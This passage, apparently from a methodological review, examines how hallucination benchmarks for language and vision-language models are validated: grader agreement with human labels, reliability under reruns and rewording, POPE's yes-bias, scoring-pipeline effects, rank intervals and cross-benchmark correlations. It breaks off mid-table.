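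The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of only 51.4% on these summaries, yet Vectara's leaderboard ranked the ten models much as the annotators did. When all kinds of hallucination are counted, the two rankings put six of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, and the annotators' ranking has two ties. The leaderboard also includes easier summaries, and HHEM may have separated the models well enough on those to produce a similar ranking.

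*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses the human labels to build a better grader, FaithJudge. Before it judges a summary, FaithJudge reads other models' summaries of the same article, with the annotators' comments on what was hallucinated in each. With nine such examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% at best without examples.

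FaithJudge's ranking of the models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It put six pairs of models in a different order from the annotators, compared with 16 for the existing leaderboard. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau is 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard.

The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the leaderboard had only six reversed pairs in the 2024 results. Tamber and colleagues used 75 articles instead of 66 and combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed in between. Such differences can change the number of reversed pairs among ten models.

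Tamber and colleagues also excluded the two groups of summaries that were hardest to classify when they calculated the 84.0% accuracy. Annotators had labelled 67 of the 750 summaries "questionable" and 84 "benign", meaning that the added information was true but absent from the article. FaithJudge flagged 57% of the questionable summaries and 40% of the benign ones. Whether these flags count as errors depends on the benchmark's definition of hallucination.

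FaithJudge reported too few hallucinations for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, three of the models that hallucinated most. This may be due to its overall error rates rather than a bias towards these models. It caught 81% of the clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound summaries. By the formula for the reported rate, a grader with these error rates reports too few hallucinations when the true rate is above about 42% and too many when it is below. For example, it would report a rate of about 17% for a model whose true rate is 5%.

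FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs human labels for every article. Adding new articles to the test means paying annotators again, while HHEM can grade a summary of any article.

### Agreement that comes from lopsided labels

A grader can also agree with people often because one label is much more common than the other. If 5% of a model's responses are hallucinated, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

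In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that two of the automatic measures they tested labelled every response as hallucinated in two sets of dialogues where most responses were. Because that label was usually right, the two measures' correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of much better graders.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six types of measure with human labels on existing datasets, and also applied the measures to the output of 37 language models. GPT-4 was the most consistent grader, with an average F1 score of 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another. A grader validated on one benchmark therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

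The measures also correlated weakly with one another in most cases, so the choice of grader could change a comparison between models. Google's Gemma models, for example, often declined to answer. They scored badly on a measure of similarity to the reference text but well with GPT-4 and Critic, which did not count a refusal as a hallucination.

### A correlation of 0.95 from ten images

Some benchmark papers report a single correlation with human judgement as proof that their grader works. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) reports a Pearson's r of 0.952, a Spearman's rho of 0.950 and a Kendall's tau of 0.889. Its benchmark, I-HallA, tests whether AI-generated pictures of subjects from science and history textbooks are factually accurate. GPT-4o answers five multiple-choice questions about each picture, such as how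 many hydrogen atoms a molecule has, and the picture's score is the share of answers that match the answer key.

For the human comparison, 53 people answered the same questions about ten images. The correlation was calculated from ten points, one per image, each pairing GPT-4o's score with the average human score. A larger group of participants makes the human averages more precise, but the number of points still depends on the number of images. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for r is about 0.80 to 0.99.

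The choice of images probably raised the correlation. Four of the ten were real images, mostly from textbooks, and the other six came from the image generators DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. On the full benchmark, real images scored about 0.86 on average, compared with 0.66 for DALL-E 3 and 0.49 for Stable Diffusion XL. If GPT-4o and the participants both scored all four real images above the six generated ones, but ordered the images within each group at random, Spearman's rho would still average 0.73. The reported rho was 0.95, so they probably also agreed to some extent within the groups, but much of the correlation may come from the difference between real and generated images.

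The correlation is also weak evidence about the ranking of image generators, because the sample included only two, and a correlation calculated from two pairs of scores is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. To test the ranking, Lim and colleagues would have needed human scores for all five generators in their benchmark, and preferably for many more.

The participants answered the benchmark's own questions about the images rather than judging whether the images were hallucinated. They did not see the prompts, and the instructions told them not to look up facts online. If an image had an error that none of its five questions covered, GPT-4o and the participants would both have missed it. The study therefore tested how well GPT-4o answers questions about images, but not whether those questions capture what people would call a hallucination.

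### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons treat human judgement as the standard, but there are good reasons to doubt it. In FaithBench, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance before they discussed their labels, even though most were specialists. Tamber and colleagues later noticed some wrong labels in the published set.

Readers often cannot tell how good the human labels are. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long texts written by models. The review checked whether each paper reported 20 details of its method, such as the instructions and the number of annotators. The median paper reported seven. About half described the instructions, 46% reported how much the annotators agreed, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample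 size. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used people to check a model grader.

Without a measure of agreement among the annotators, a reader cannot tell whether the grader made the error when its judgement differs from theirs. The labels may still be good despite the missing details; Mei and colleagues did not assess their quality.

Even a few wrong human labels can make a good grader look bad when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, the grader is perfect, and an annotator mislabels 5% of each kind of response. The annotator misses five hallucinations and wrongly labels 45 sound responses as hallucinated, so 140 responses are labelled as hallucinated. The grader flags only 95 of those 140, so its sensitivity appears to be 68% instead of 100%.

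A second annotator greatly reduces labelling errors. If both annotators mislabel 5% of the responses and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of the responses and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If an adjudicator then settles every disagreement correctly, only that 0.25% remain mislabelled. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the annotators disagreed on 9.7% of the answers, close to the 9.5% expected under these assumptions.

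However, two annotators can make the same mistakes, and can agree almost perfectly while applying the wrong definition. If the rules had told both annotators to label every unsupported detail as a hallucination, kappa might have been just as high, but the labels would not have measured factual correctness. Readers therefore need the written rules to be published with the agreement figure, so that they can check which definition the annotators applied.

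Agreement between annotators should be measured before they discuss their labels. FaithBench reports agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but its annotators had already discussed their differences, and the figure covers only summaries labelled sound or clearly hallucinated. When the benign and questionable labels are included, agreement falls to between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on how the labels are grouped.

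## Checking that scores and rankings repeat

Even when a benchmark's grader agrees with people, its ranking of the models can change from one run to the next. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

Two procedures test for this:

1. **Rerun the same items.** Give the same models the same items with new random seeds, which are the numbers that start a model's random choices. The correlation between the models' scores in the two runs is the test-retest reliability.
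2. **Run a reworded version.** Write a second version of each item that tests the same thing in different words, and give it to the same models. The correlation between the scores on the two versions is the parallel-forms reliability.

If the grader is a language model, a rerun can change both the responses and the verdicts. Grading the stored responses a second time shows how much of the change comes from the grader alone.

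### Six benchmarks for vision-language models

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, applied both procedures to benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model hallucinates when its response contradicts the image. The researchers tested 20 checkpoints, or versions, from nine families of open-source models. Their framework, HQM, has four indicators:

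| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | r(S, S_retest) |
| Parallel-forms reliability | r(S, S_parallel) |
| Content validity | N_valid / N |
| Criterion validity | r(S, S_human) |

S is the models' scores in the original run, and r is Pearson's correlation coefficient. To measure the two kinds of validity, people examined a random sample from each benchmark. They counted the valid items (N_valid), meaning those with a clear question, a correct reference answer and the intended type of hallucination. They also judged whether the models' responses contradicted the images, which gave the human scores (S_human).

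| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no questions | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER-d | Yes/no questions | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER-g | Image descriptions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Image descriptions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal | Free answers | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free answers | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |
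| HQH | Free answers | 0.9977 | 0.9856 | 0.9556 |

Yan and colleagues built the last benchmark, HQH, themselves. Content validity was 0.84 for POPE, 0.90 for AMBER-d and only 0.74 for one of the benchmarks with open-ended tasks. POPE's score means that 16% of its sampled items were faulty, compared with 2.8% in the SimpleQA audit. The researchers mainly blame errors in the image collections from which the benchmarks took their labels.

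Someone who had only rerun POPE would have found an almost perfect correlation. Rewording its questions reduced the correlation to 0.36.

### Models that say yes whatever the question

Each POPE question asks whether a named object is in an image, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. To create the reworded version, Yan and colleagues negated the questions, so that every correct "yes" became a "no" and vice versa. A model that answers from the image should switch its answers too, so if it said yes to 30% of the original questions, it should say yes to 70% of the negated ones.

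| Model | "Yes" on original | Expected on negated | Actual on negated | Accuracy on original | Accuracy on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 88.3% | 11.7% | 81.8% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| Otter | 75.9% | 24.1% | 80.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 20.2% | 79.8% | 18.4% | 54.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 32.5% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 79.1% | 50.0% |

The first two models mostly answered yes to both versions, and the other two mostly answered no. This tendency to give the same answer whatever the question is called response bias. Qwen-VL-7B was 24 points more accurate than MiniGPT4-Llama2 on the original questions, but all four scored at about chance on the negated ones.

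Response bias may not be the only cause, because negated questions are also harder to understand. A model that overlooks the negation answers wrongly whenever it has read the image correctly. If Qwen-VL-7B had always overlooked the negation, it would have scored about 21% on the negated questions. It scored 50% by answering no almost every time, which fits response bias better. Otter's results could reflect both problems.

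POPE's high criterion validity did not reveal the bias, because people judged the responses to the original questions. If a model answers yes when asked about a dog that is not in the image, a person and an automatic grader both count a hallucination, whether the model misread the image or answers yes to every question.

*CAST* (2026), a paper on reducing such errors, cites earlier research that attributes the yes-bias to training on instructions with mostly positive answers. The bias also depends on which absent objects the questions name. *RelCheck* (2026) reports that LLaVA v1, an early vision-language model, said yes to 76% of POPE questions when the absent objects were chosen at random. The share rose to 86% when the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside something in the image, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. In that harder set, the model claimed to see about 74%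 of the absent objects.

LLaVA v1's successor, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was much less biased toward answering yes. On the set whose absent objects are common, LLaVA v1 answered yes to 80% of the questions, while the counts in *CAST* show that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 54%. POPE's parallel-forms reliability might therefore be higher for newer models, but checking this would require a new test with negated questions.

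*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) measures the bias as the percentage of yes answers minus 50. On a test where half the correct answers are yes and half are no, a positive value means the model answers yes too often. On the original questions, the value was +38.3 for MiniGPT4-Llama2 and −17.5 for Qwen-VL-7B. Publishing this value next to the accuracy requires no new responses.

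### Image descriptions and free answers

In AMBER-g, models describe images, and the score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Yan and colleagues changed the instruction from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image".

| Model | Words, original | Words, reworded | Invented objects, original | Invented objects, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 10 | 15.1% | 3.7% |
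| Otter | 47 | 63 | 10.2% | 12.8% |

Otter hallucinates less than InstructBLIP under the first instruction and more under the second. Yan and colleagues attribute such changes to length, because longer descriptions tend to contain more hallucinations. A benchmark of this kind therefore has to control response length, or at least report it.

On MMHal and GAVIE, the reworded version agreed with the original as closely as a rerun did, so rewording added no noticeable instability. The remaining instability probably comes mostly from the grader, GPT-4o, which scored how severe the hallucinations in each response were. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored similar responses inconsistently.

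GAVIE had a test-retest reliability of 0.91, but only two of the top five models in one run were also in the top five in the other. Pearson's r can stay high even when the top-ranked models change, so a reliability study should also report those changes and a rank correlation.

### The researchers' own benchmark

Yan and colleagues designed HQH to avoid these problems. It has 4,000 questions about images, 500 on each of eight subjects, including counting, colour and the position of objects. A language model drafted the questions from existing image labels, and people removed the faulty ones.

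The models give free-form answers, and GPT-4o grades the text without seeing the image. It first decides whether the main answer matches the reference answer, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. The overall hallucination rate is the share of responses with a wrong main answer or at least one such claim. Counting the additional claims changes the ranking. GLM-4V-9B had the second-lowest error rate on main answers, at 32.1%, but only the fifth-lowest overall rate, at 42.2%, because it added many false details. GPT-4o went from third-lowest to lowest, at 37.0%.

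HQH did well on both kinds of reliability, but its advantage over POPE is partly due to how Yan and colleagues tested them. They negated the yes/no questions but only rephrased the free-answer ones with synonyms. A model can misunderstand a negation without having any trouble with synonyms, so POPE's 0.3563 and HQH's 0.9856 reflect changes of very different severity.

The researchers also evaluated their own benchmark with indicators that had guided its design, and the annotators came from their institute. GPT-4o was both the grader and the top-ranked model. The 20 checkpoints are now old, and because several belong to the same family, they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would. An independent team would need to repeat the study with current models.

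### How unreliability limits correlations

Suppose that each model's observed score X on a benchmark is the sum of a true score T_X and a random error that is unrelated to it. The reliability r_XX is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

r_XX = σ²(T_X) / σ²(X)

If two runs have equally large but unrelated errors, the runs correlate only because they share the same true scores, and their correlation equals the reliability, r_XX. We can therefore estimate reliability by correlating the original scores with those from a rerun or a reworded version.

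Now suppose that a second benchmark gives the observed scores Y, with errors unrelated to those in X. The covariance between X and Y then comes entirely from the true scores, so the expected correlation is

r_XY = Cov(T_X, T_Y) / [σ(X) × σ(Y)] = ρ_T × √(r_XX × r_YY)

Here ρ_T is the correlation between the true scores. It cannot exceed 1, so the expected correlation between the benchmarks cannot exceed √(r_XX × r_YY), the attenuation limit.

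POPE has a parallel-forms reliability of 0.3563. If we assume a reliability of 0.90 for another benchmark, the limit is √(0.3563 × 0.90), or about 0.57. This is the correlation we would expect if the two benchmarks measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then be close to the maximum, and dividing it by the limit gives an estimate of 0.88 for ρ_T.

This correction depends on the reliability estimates, which are imprecise with only 20 checkpoints. The 95% interval for POPE's estimate of 0.3563 runs from about −0.10 to 0.69. At the upper end, the attenuation limit is 0.79 instead of 0.57, while a negative value gives no usable limit.

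The limit also holds only if the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated. Response bias violates this assumption if both benchmarks use yes/no questions, because a model that answers yes too often does so on both. This shared bias can raise the correlation above 0.57 even if the benchmarks agree no better about hallucination. With a small sample of models, the correlation can also exceed the limit by chance. The formula applies to Pearson's r and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

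Reliability also depends on which models are tested. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. If someone tests only the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability falls to 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.50. Adding a few very weak models would raise reliability again without helping anyone choose between the leading models.

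### Intervals for ranks

A rerun uses the same items, so it cannot show whether a different selection of items would have changed the ranking. Bootstrapping, which Peng and colleagues used for their human baseline, can estimate this from the existing responses. The researcher randomly draws as many items as the benchmark contains, with replacement, and ranks all the models on that same sample. After repeating this many times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

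Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report such intervals for a competition between hallucination detectors. Each detector had to mark the false passages in responses about images and name the type of error. The main ranking used a correlation between the detector's markings and those of human annotators. The organisers resampled the test 25,000 times. The top five of the English ranking were:

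| Team | Score | Mean rank | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.433 | 2.9 | 1–10 |
| vroom-vroom | 0.425 | 3.1 | 1–9 |
| medusa | 0.417 | 3.7 | 1–12 |
| dynamos | 0.388 | 5.2 | 1–12 |
| champ | 0.372 | 6.5 | 1–15 |

TÜRKSAT finished only 0.008 ahead of the second team, which scored higher than TÜRKSAT in 45% of the resamples. TÜRKSAT won on this set of items, but that is weak evidence that it had the best detector.

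However, the published intervals look too wide. TÜRKSAT's score has an interval of 0.29 to 0.57, a margin of about 0.14. The English test had 1,201 items, each scored between −1 and 1, so resampling all the items independently would give a margin of at most about 0.05, or about 0.03 if the item scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. The resamples may have contained far fewer items than the test. With a margin of 0.03, the order of the first three teams would still be uncertain, but TÜRKSAT would be very unlikely to fall to tenth place.

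The ranking also depended on where the items came from. People wrote some of the false responses, while others were random samples of models' output. Spearman's rho between the rankings on these two groups was 0.68 in English and 0.58 in Chinese. The scoring may partly explain the difference. A baseline that marked nothing as false got full credit for every response without an error, so it scored 0.30 on the random English samples and 0.01 on the human-written ones. Detectors that rarely mark anything therefore do better on the random samples. Bootstrapping within one group of items cannot show how the ranking changes between groups.

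### When the scoring rules change the ranking

Two benchmarks can disagree even with the same models and similar questions, because they process the responses differently. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. These share many steps with hallucination benchmarks, such as extracting an answer from a longer response.

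Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, test how well models rate the severity of a software vulnerability and identify who carried out an attack. Their rankings of the ten models had a tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, of only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Without ties, this would mean that the two benchmarks ranked about 16 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders for severity and about 17 for attribution.

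Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to incompatible scoring. For severity, one benchmark's score is an average error, where lower is better, and the other's is a percentage, where higher is better. For attribution, CTI-Bench's lenient rule gives credit for naming a related group of attackers, while AthenaBench accepts only the right group. Llama-3.3 scored 70% under the lenient rule, 44% under CTI-Bench's strict rule and 0% on AthenaBench. CTI-Bench has only 50 attribution questions, so chance probably contributed too.

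The effect of answer extraction is easier to isolate, because a researcher can apply different rules to the same stored responses. On RedSage-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions, a response must consist of the correct letter alone under the exact-match rule, but only has to start with that letter under the prefix rule.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% |
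| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |

Foundation-Sec ranks second of these five models under the first rule and last under the second, although the responses are the same. Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then added an explanation, which counts as an error under the exact-match rule.

Responses without a recognisable answer cause a similar problem. On one CTI-Bench task, the scoring program could extract an answer from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The program left out the other 998 and reported an accuracy of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. In a hallucination benchmark, counting unreadable responses as abstentions would make the model look cautious, while counting them as wrong would make it look as if it hallucinated constantly. The benchmark's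 results should therefore list the number of unreadable responses separately.

A rerun will not expose such faults, because they recur every time. On another benchmark, SecEval, the response length limit was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's server accepted, so every request failed. The scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a higher limit, the model scored 81.4%.

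Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks with standardised prompts, settings and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Each move of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 bootstrap samples, so the selection of questions does not explain these moves. The standardised rankings are not necessarily correct, because they depend on a single language model as the judge and on other debatable choices.

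POPE has the same problem, even though its answers are only "yes" or "no". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four methods that researchers may mean by a POPE evaluation, including searching the model's text for "yes" or "no". It also surveys published results and reports that the method could not be verified for any of them. Benchmark makers can prevent this uncertainty by publishing the scoring program and the raw responses, so that others can rescore the responses without running the models again.

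### A consistent scale without an objective comparison

A set of measurements can also be consistent without measuring what its name suggests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) introduced a questionnaire of that name for people who have just used a chatbot. They rate ten statements, such as that the response was factually reliable or that the chatbot invented sources. In the study, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots, giving 386 completed questionnaires.

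The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.90. Alpha measures internal consistency, or how far the answers to different statements rise and fall together:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − Σσ²_i / σ²_total]

Here k is the number of statements, σ²_i is the variance of the answers to statement i, and σ²_total is the variance of the total score, after reversing the answers to negative statements. With ten statements of equal variance, an alpha of 0.87 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.4 between statements.

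This consistency does not show that the scale detects hallucinations. A person who misses a false claim may rate the chatbot as accurate, well sourced and logical, and those ratings will agree with one another. Müller and colleagues say that the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared it with an objective measure of hallucination. By the attenuation formula, a scale with an alpha of 0.87 could correlate at up to 0.93 with a perfectly reliable objective measure, but the actual correlation could be zero.

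The alpha may also be lower in ordinary use. Participants had to ask trick questions, such as questions about people who do not exist. This made the ratings vary more, which tends to raise alpha. No one has tested whether the same person would give similar ratings on another occasion.

Müller and colleagues propose collecting at least 200 conversations, having experts check the facts in each transcript, and comparing the results with the users' ratings. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40. They write that if it is below 0.20, the scale does not measure what its name implies and needs a new name or structure.

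## Comparing the ranking with other hallucination benchmarks

If two benchmarks both measure hallucination, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Researchers test this agreement, called convergent validity, by scoring a group of models on both benchmarks and calculating a rank correlation. The result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks they choose, so they should make those choices and state what they expect before seeing any scores.

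### The procedure

1. List the benchmarks that should agree with the new one and those that should agree less, with an expected correlation for each.
2. Choose the models by a written rule, leaving out any that helped to select the new benchmark's items.
3. Run every model on every benchmark with the same model version, tools, reasoning settings and permission to abstain.
4. Make all the scores run in the same direction, use the same denominator, and calculate the rank correlations.
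5. Report each correlation with its interval, the number of models and the share of model pairs in the same order.

The first step forces researchers to decide what each benchmark measures. For a new closed-book test, the predictions might be:

| Reference benchmark | What it measures | Predicted Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of short facts | At least 0.7 |
| FACTS, closed-book test | Recall of obscure facts | At least 0.7 |
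| FACTS, grounding test | Faithfulness to a document | Below 0.5 |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Faithfulness of summaries | Below 0.5 |

These thresholds are only examples, and they should be lower for an unreliable benchmark because of the attenuation limit. The low predictions in the last two rows are based on cases like o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which swapped places between the two FACTS tests.

The second step matters because a benchmark can reproduce the ranking of familiar models but fail on new ones. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks and hid some of the models from the agents. The researchers measured agreement between the substitute and original rankings separately for pairs that included at least one hidden model. With 20 models, five of them hidden, that would be 85 of the 190 pairs.

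Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark orders the same way as the reference. They leave out pairs that are tied on the reference and count a tie on the new benchmark as an error. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau.

Copying scores from published leaderboards avoids the third step, but the models may have had different tools on each benchmark. If some models had search on only one of the two benchmarks, that alone can change the ranking.

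### Criteria fixed before the results

Siddiqui and Perera (2026) provide a good example of the procedure from outside hallucination research. In *RehearsalBench*, they tested how well language models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff. They wanted to know whether the models would rank the same way when forecasting real organisational changes. They wrote down five criteria before running the benchmark and later added a sixth, which they marked as a later addition.

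| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho for 12 models | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest rho after leaving out one source of real changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest rho after leaving out one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Test of whether the models differ on the real changes | p below 0.2 | p = 0.07 |
| Rho without changes whose source a model recognised (added later) | At least 0.4 | 0.83 |

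Leaving out one source or model at a time shows whether the agreement depends on a single case. Here the result depended most on two changes at one US bank, and rho fell to 0.73 without them.

Siddiqui and Perera also used a permutation test to find out how often chance would produce such a high correlation. They shuffled the real-change scores among the 12 models 10,000 times and recalculated rho each time. The p-value was 0.0002, so a shuffled ranking almost never matched the benchmark as closely as the real one did. The p-value of 0.07 in the table is from a test of whether the models differ at all in how well they forecast real changes, and the evidence for that is weaker. The models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly equal scores, and their order could easily change.

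The 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92 comes from resampling the real changes while keeping the models and the benchmark ranking fixed. It shows how much the result might vary with other changes, but not with other models.

The plan had gaps, since Siddiqui and Perera chose the final set of 33 real changes after the benchmark results were available, and some of their thresholds were lenient. They also acknowledge that the agreement may partly reflect how well the models judge their own uncertainty, because judging it well raises both scores. But readers can see which decisions were made before the results, and can discount the others. They can also discount the comparison to LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The plan allowed that comparison only if LMArena listed every model. One model was missing, so Siddiqui and Perera label the result as an afterthought.

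### How many models are needed

A correlation calculated from a few models is imprecise, and its margin of error is lopsided. If the true correlation is 0.9, a small sample can easily give 0.6 but can never give 1.2. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which makes the errors roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n models, the standard error of z is approximately 1/√(n − 3). The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both ends back to correlations:

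r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

For a correlation of 0.7 and 20 models, z is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96/√17, or 0.475. The interval for z runs from 0.392 to 1.343, which corresponds to correlations from 0.37 to 0.87.

| Models | Approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

A researcher who observes 0.7 and wants the whole interval to lie above 0.4 needs at least 23 models. The formula applies to Pearson's r and to independent models. The true interval is somewhat wider for Spearman's rho. For Kendall's tau, the simplest method is to bootstrap the models.

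In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested language models on dialogue games in 30 languages. They compared the English ranking of five models with four other rankings, but five models are too few for almost any conclusion.

| Other ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (people's preferences) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
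| HLE (expert-level questions) | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

The highest and lowest tau differ by the ordering of only three pairs of models. Two unrelated rankings of five models would reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Hakimov and colleagues call the coefficients descriptive rather than significant. They also warn that the developers reported the outside scores under different protocols. Much of the disagreement, they add, comes from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third on the English games and 91st on LMArena.

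They nevertheless write that they would expect this pattern if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss. But random error would also lower the agreement, and high correlations could have served as evidence that the games were valid. Researchers can present either result as a success unless they say beforehand which one they expect.

### Related models and very weak models

A comparison of many models can provide less evidence than it appears to if some of the models are related. Models from one family share training data and methods, so they tend to have similar strengths. If one model does well on both benchmarks, others in its family probably will too, so each of them adds less evidence than an unrelated model would.

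For families of m models each, a rough correction is

effective models = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ_X × ρ_Y]

Here ρ_X is the correlation between siblings' scores on the first benchmark, and ρ_Y is the same for the second. Siblings cause a problem only if their scores are correlated on both benchmarks. If a researcher tests 20 models from five families of four, and both sibling correlations are 0.8, the sample is equivalent to about seven independent models. The interval for a correlation of 0.7 then widens from [0.37, 0.87] to [−0.11, 0.95]. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one model per family or by bootstrapping whole families instead of single models.

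Very weak models cause the opposite problem, because they raise the correlation. If two benchmarks rank ten models with a Spearman's rho of 0, adding a tiny model that comes last on both raises rho to 0.25. Adding a second and a third, also at the bottom and in the same order on both benchmarks, raises it to 0.42 and then 0.55. The two rankings of the original ten models, which are the ones a customer might use, are still uncorrelated.

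A sensible rule is to include only models that readers might choose between, or to report the correlation with and without the weakest models. Cutting the list too far also makes the correlation less reliable, because random error matters more when all the models have similar scores.

### Nine benchmarks that disagreed

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) includes one of the few published tables that compare many hallucination benchmarks with one another. It covers nine, among them TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, XSum, which tests the accuracy of summaries, and three parts of HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises hallucinated text. These are some of the 36 correlations:

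| Pair of benchmarks | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| HaluEval summarisation and HaluEval dialogue | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval dialogue | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA and TruthfulQA | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval question answering | −0.50 |
| TriviaQA and XSum | −0.72 |

The 36 correlations average 0.06, and 15 are negative. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a model's rank on one of these benchmarks was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. The highest correlation is between two parts of the same collection, which share a format as well as a subject.

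The table cannot show that the benchmarks are unrelated. Its coefficients are consistent with a calculation from nine models, although the paper lists ten. With nine models, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0 runs from −0.66 to 0.66. Among 36 pairs of unrelated benchmarks, about two would have correlations above 0.70 or below −0.70 by chance, and only one pair in the table does.

The models were also closely related. All were small open models, and at least eight of the ten were versions of either Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. If the Mistral versions did better on trivia and the Llama versions on summaries, the correlation of −0.72 would mostly reflect one difference between two base models. Conclusions about today's hallucination benchmarks would require repeating the comparison with current models from many developers.

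The same paper shows why criteria should be fixed in advance. Its own method ranks models without an answer key, by checking whether other models support their claims. A version that gives more weight to models that seem more certain correlated at 0.82 with an average ranking from ten benchmark measures, compared with 0.77 for the unweighted version. However, the researchers chose the weighting strength that gave the highest correlation, so the 0.82 is probably too optimistic for new models. The average ranking is also an odd standard, since the benchmarks behind it hardly agreed with one another.

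### New questions compared with older tests

A more recent comparison found much better agreement. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) presents a system that generates new test questions on demand, so models cannot have memorised them. For hallucination, it writes questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and a model loses points only for wrong answers, not for abstaining. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with that of an existing leaderboard that combines older tests.

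The two rankings put 77.9% of 190 model pairs in the same order. Without ties, that would be a tau of 0.56, and the reported value is 0.57. The reported Spearman's rho is 0.71, with an interval of about 0.39 to 0.88 if the 190 pairs come from 20 independent models. Agreement varied with the older test:

| Older test | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
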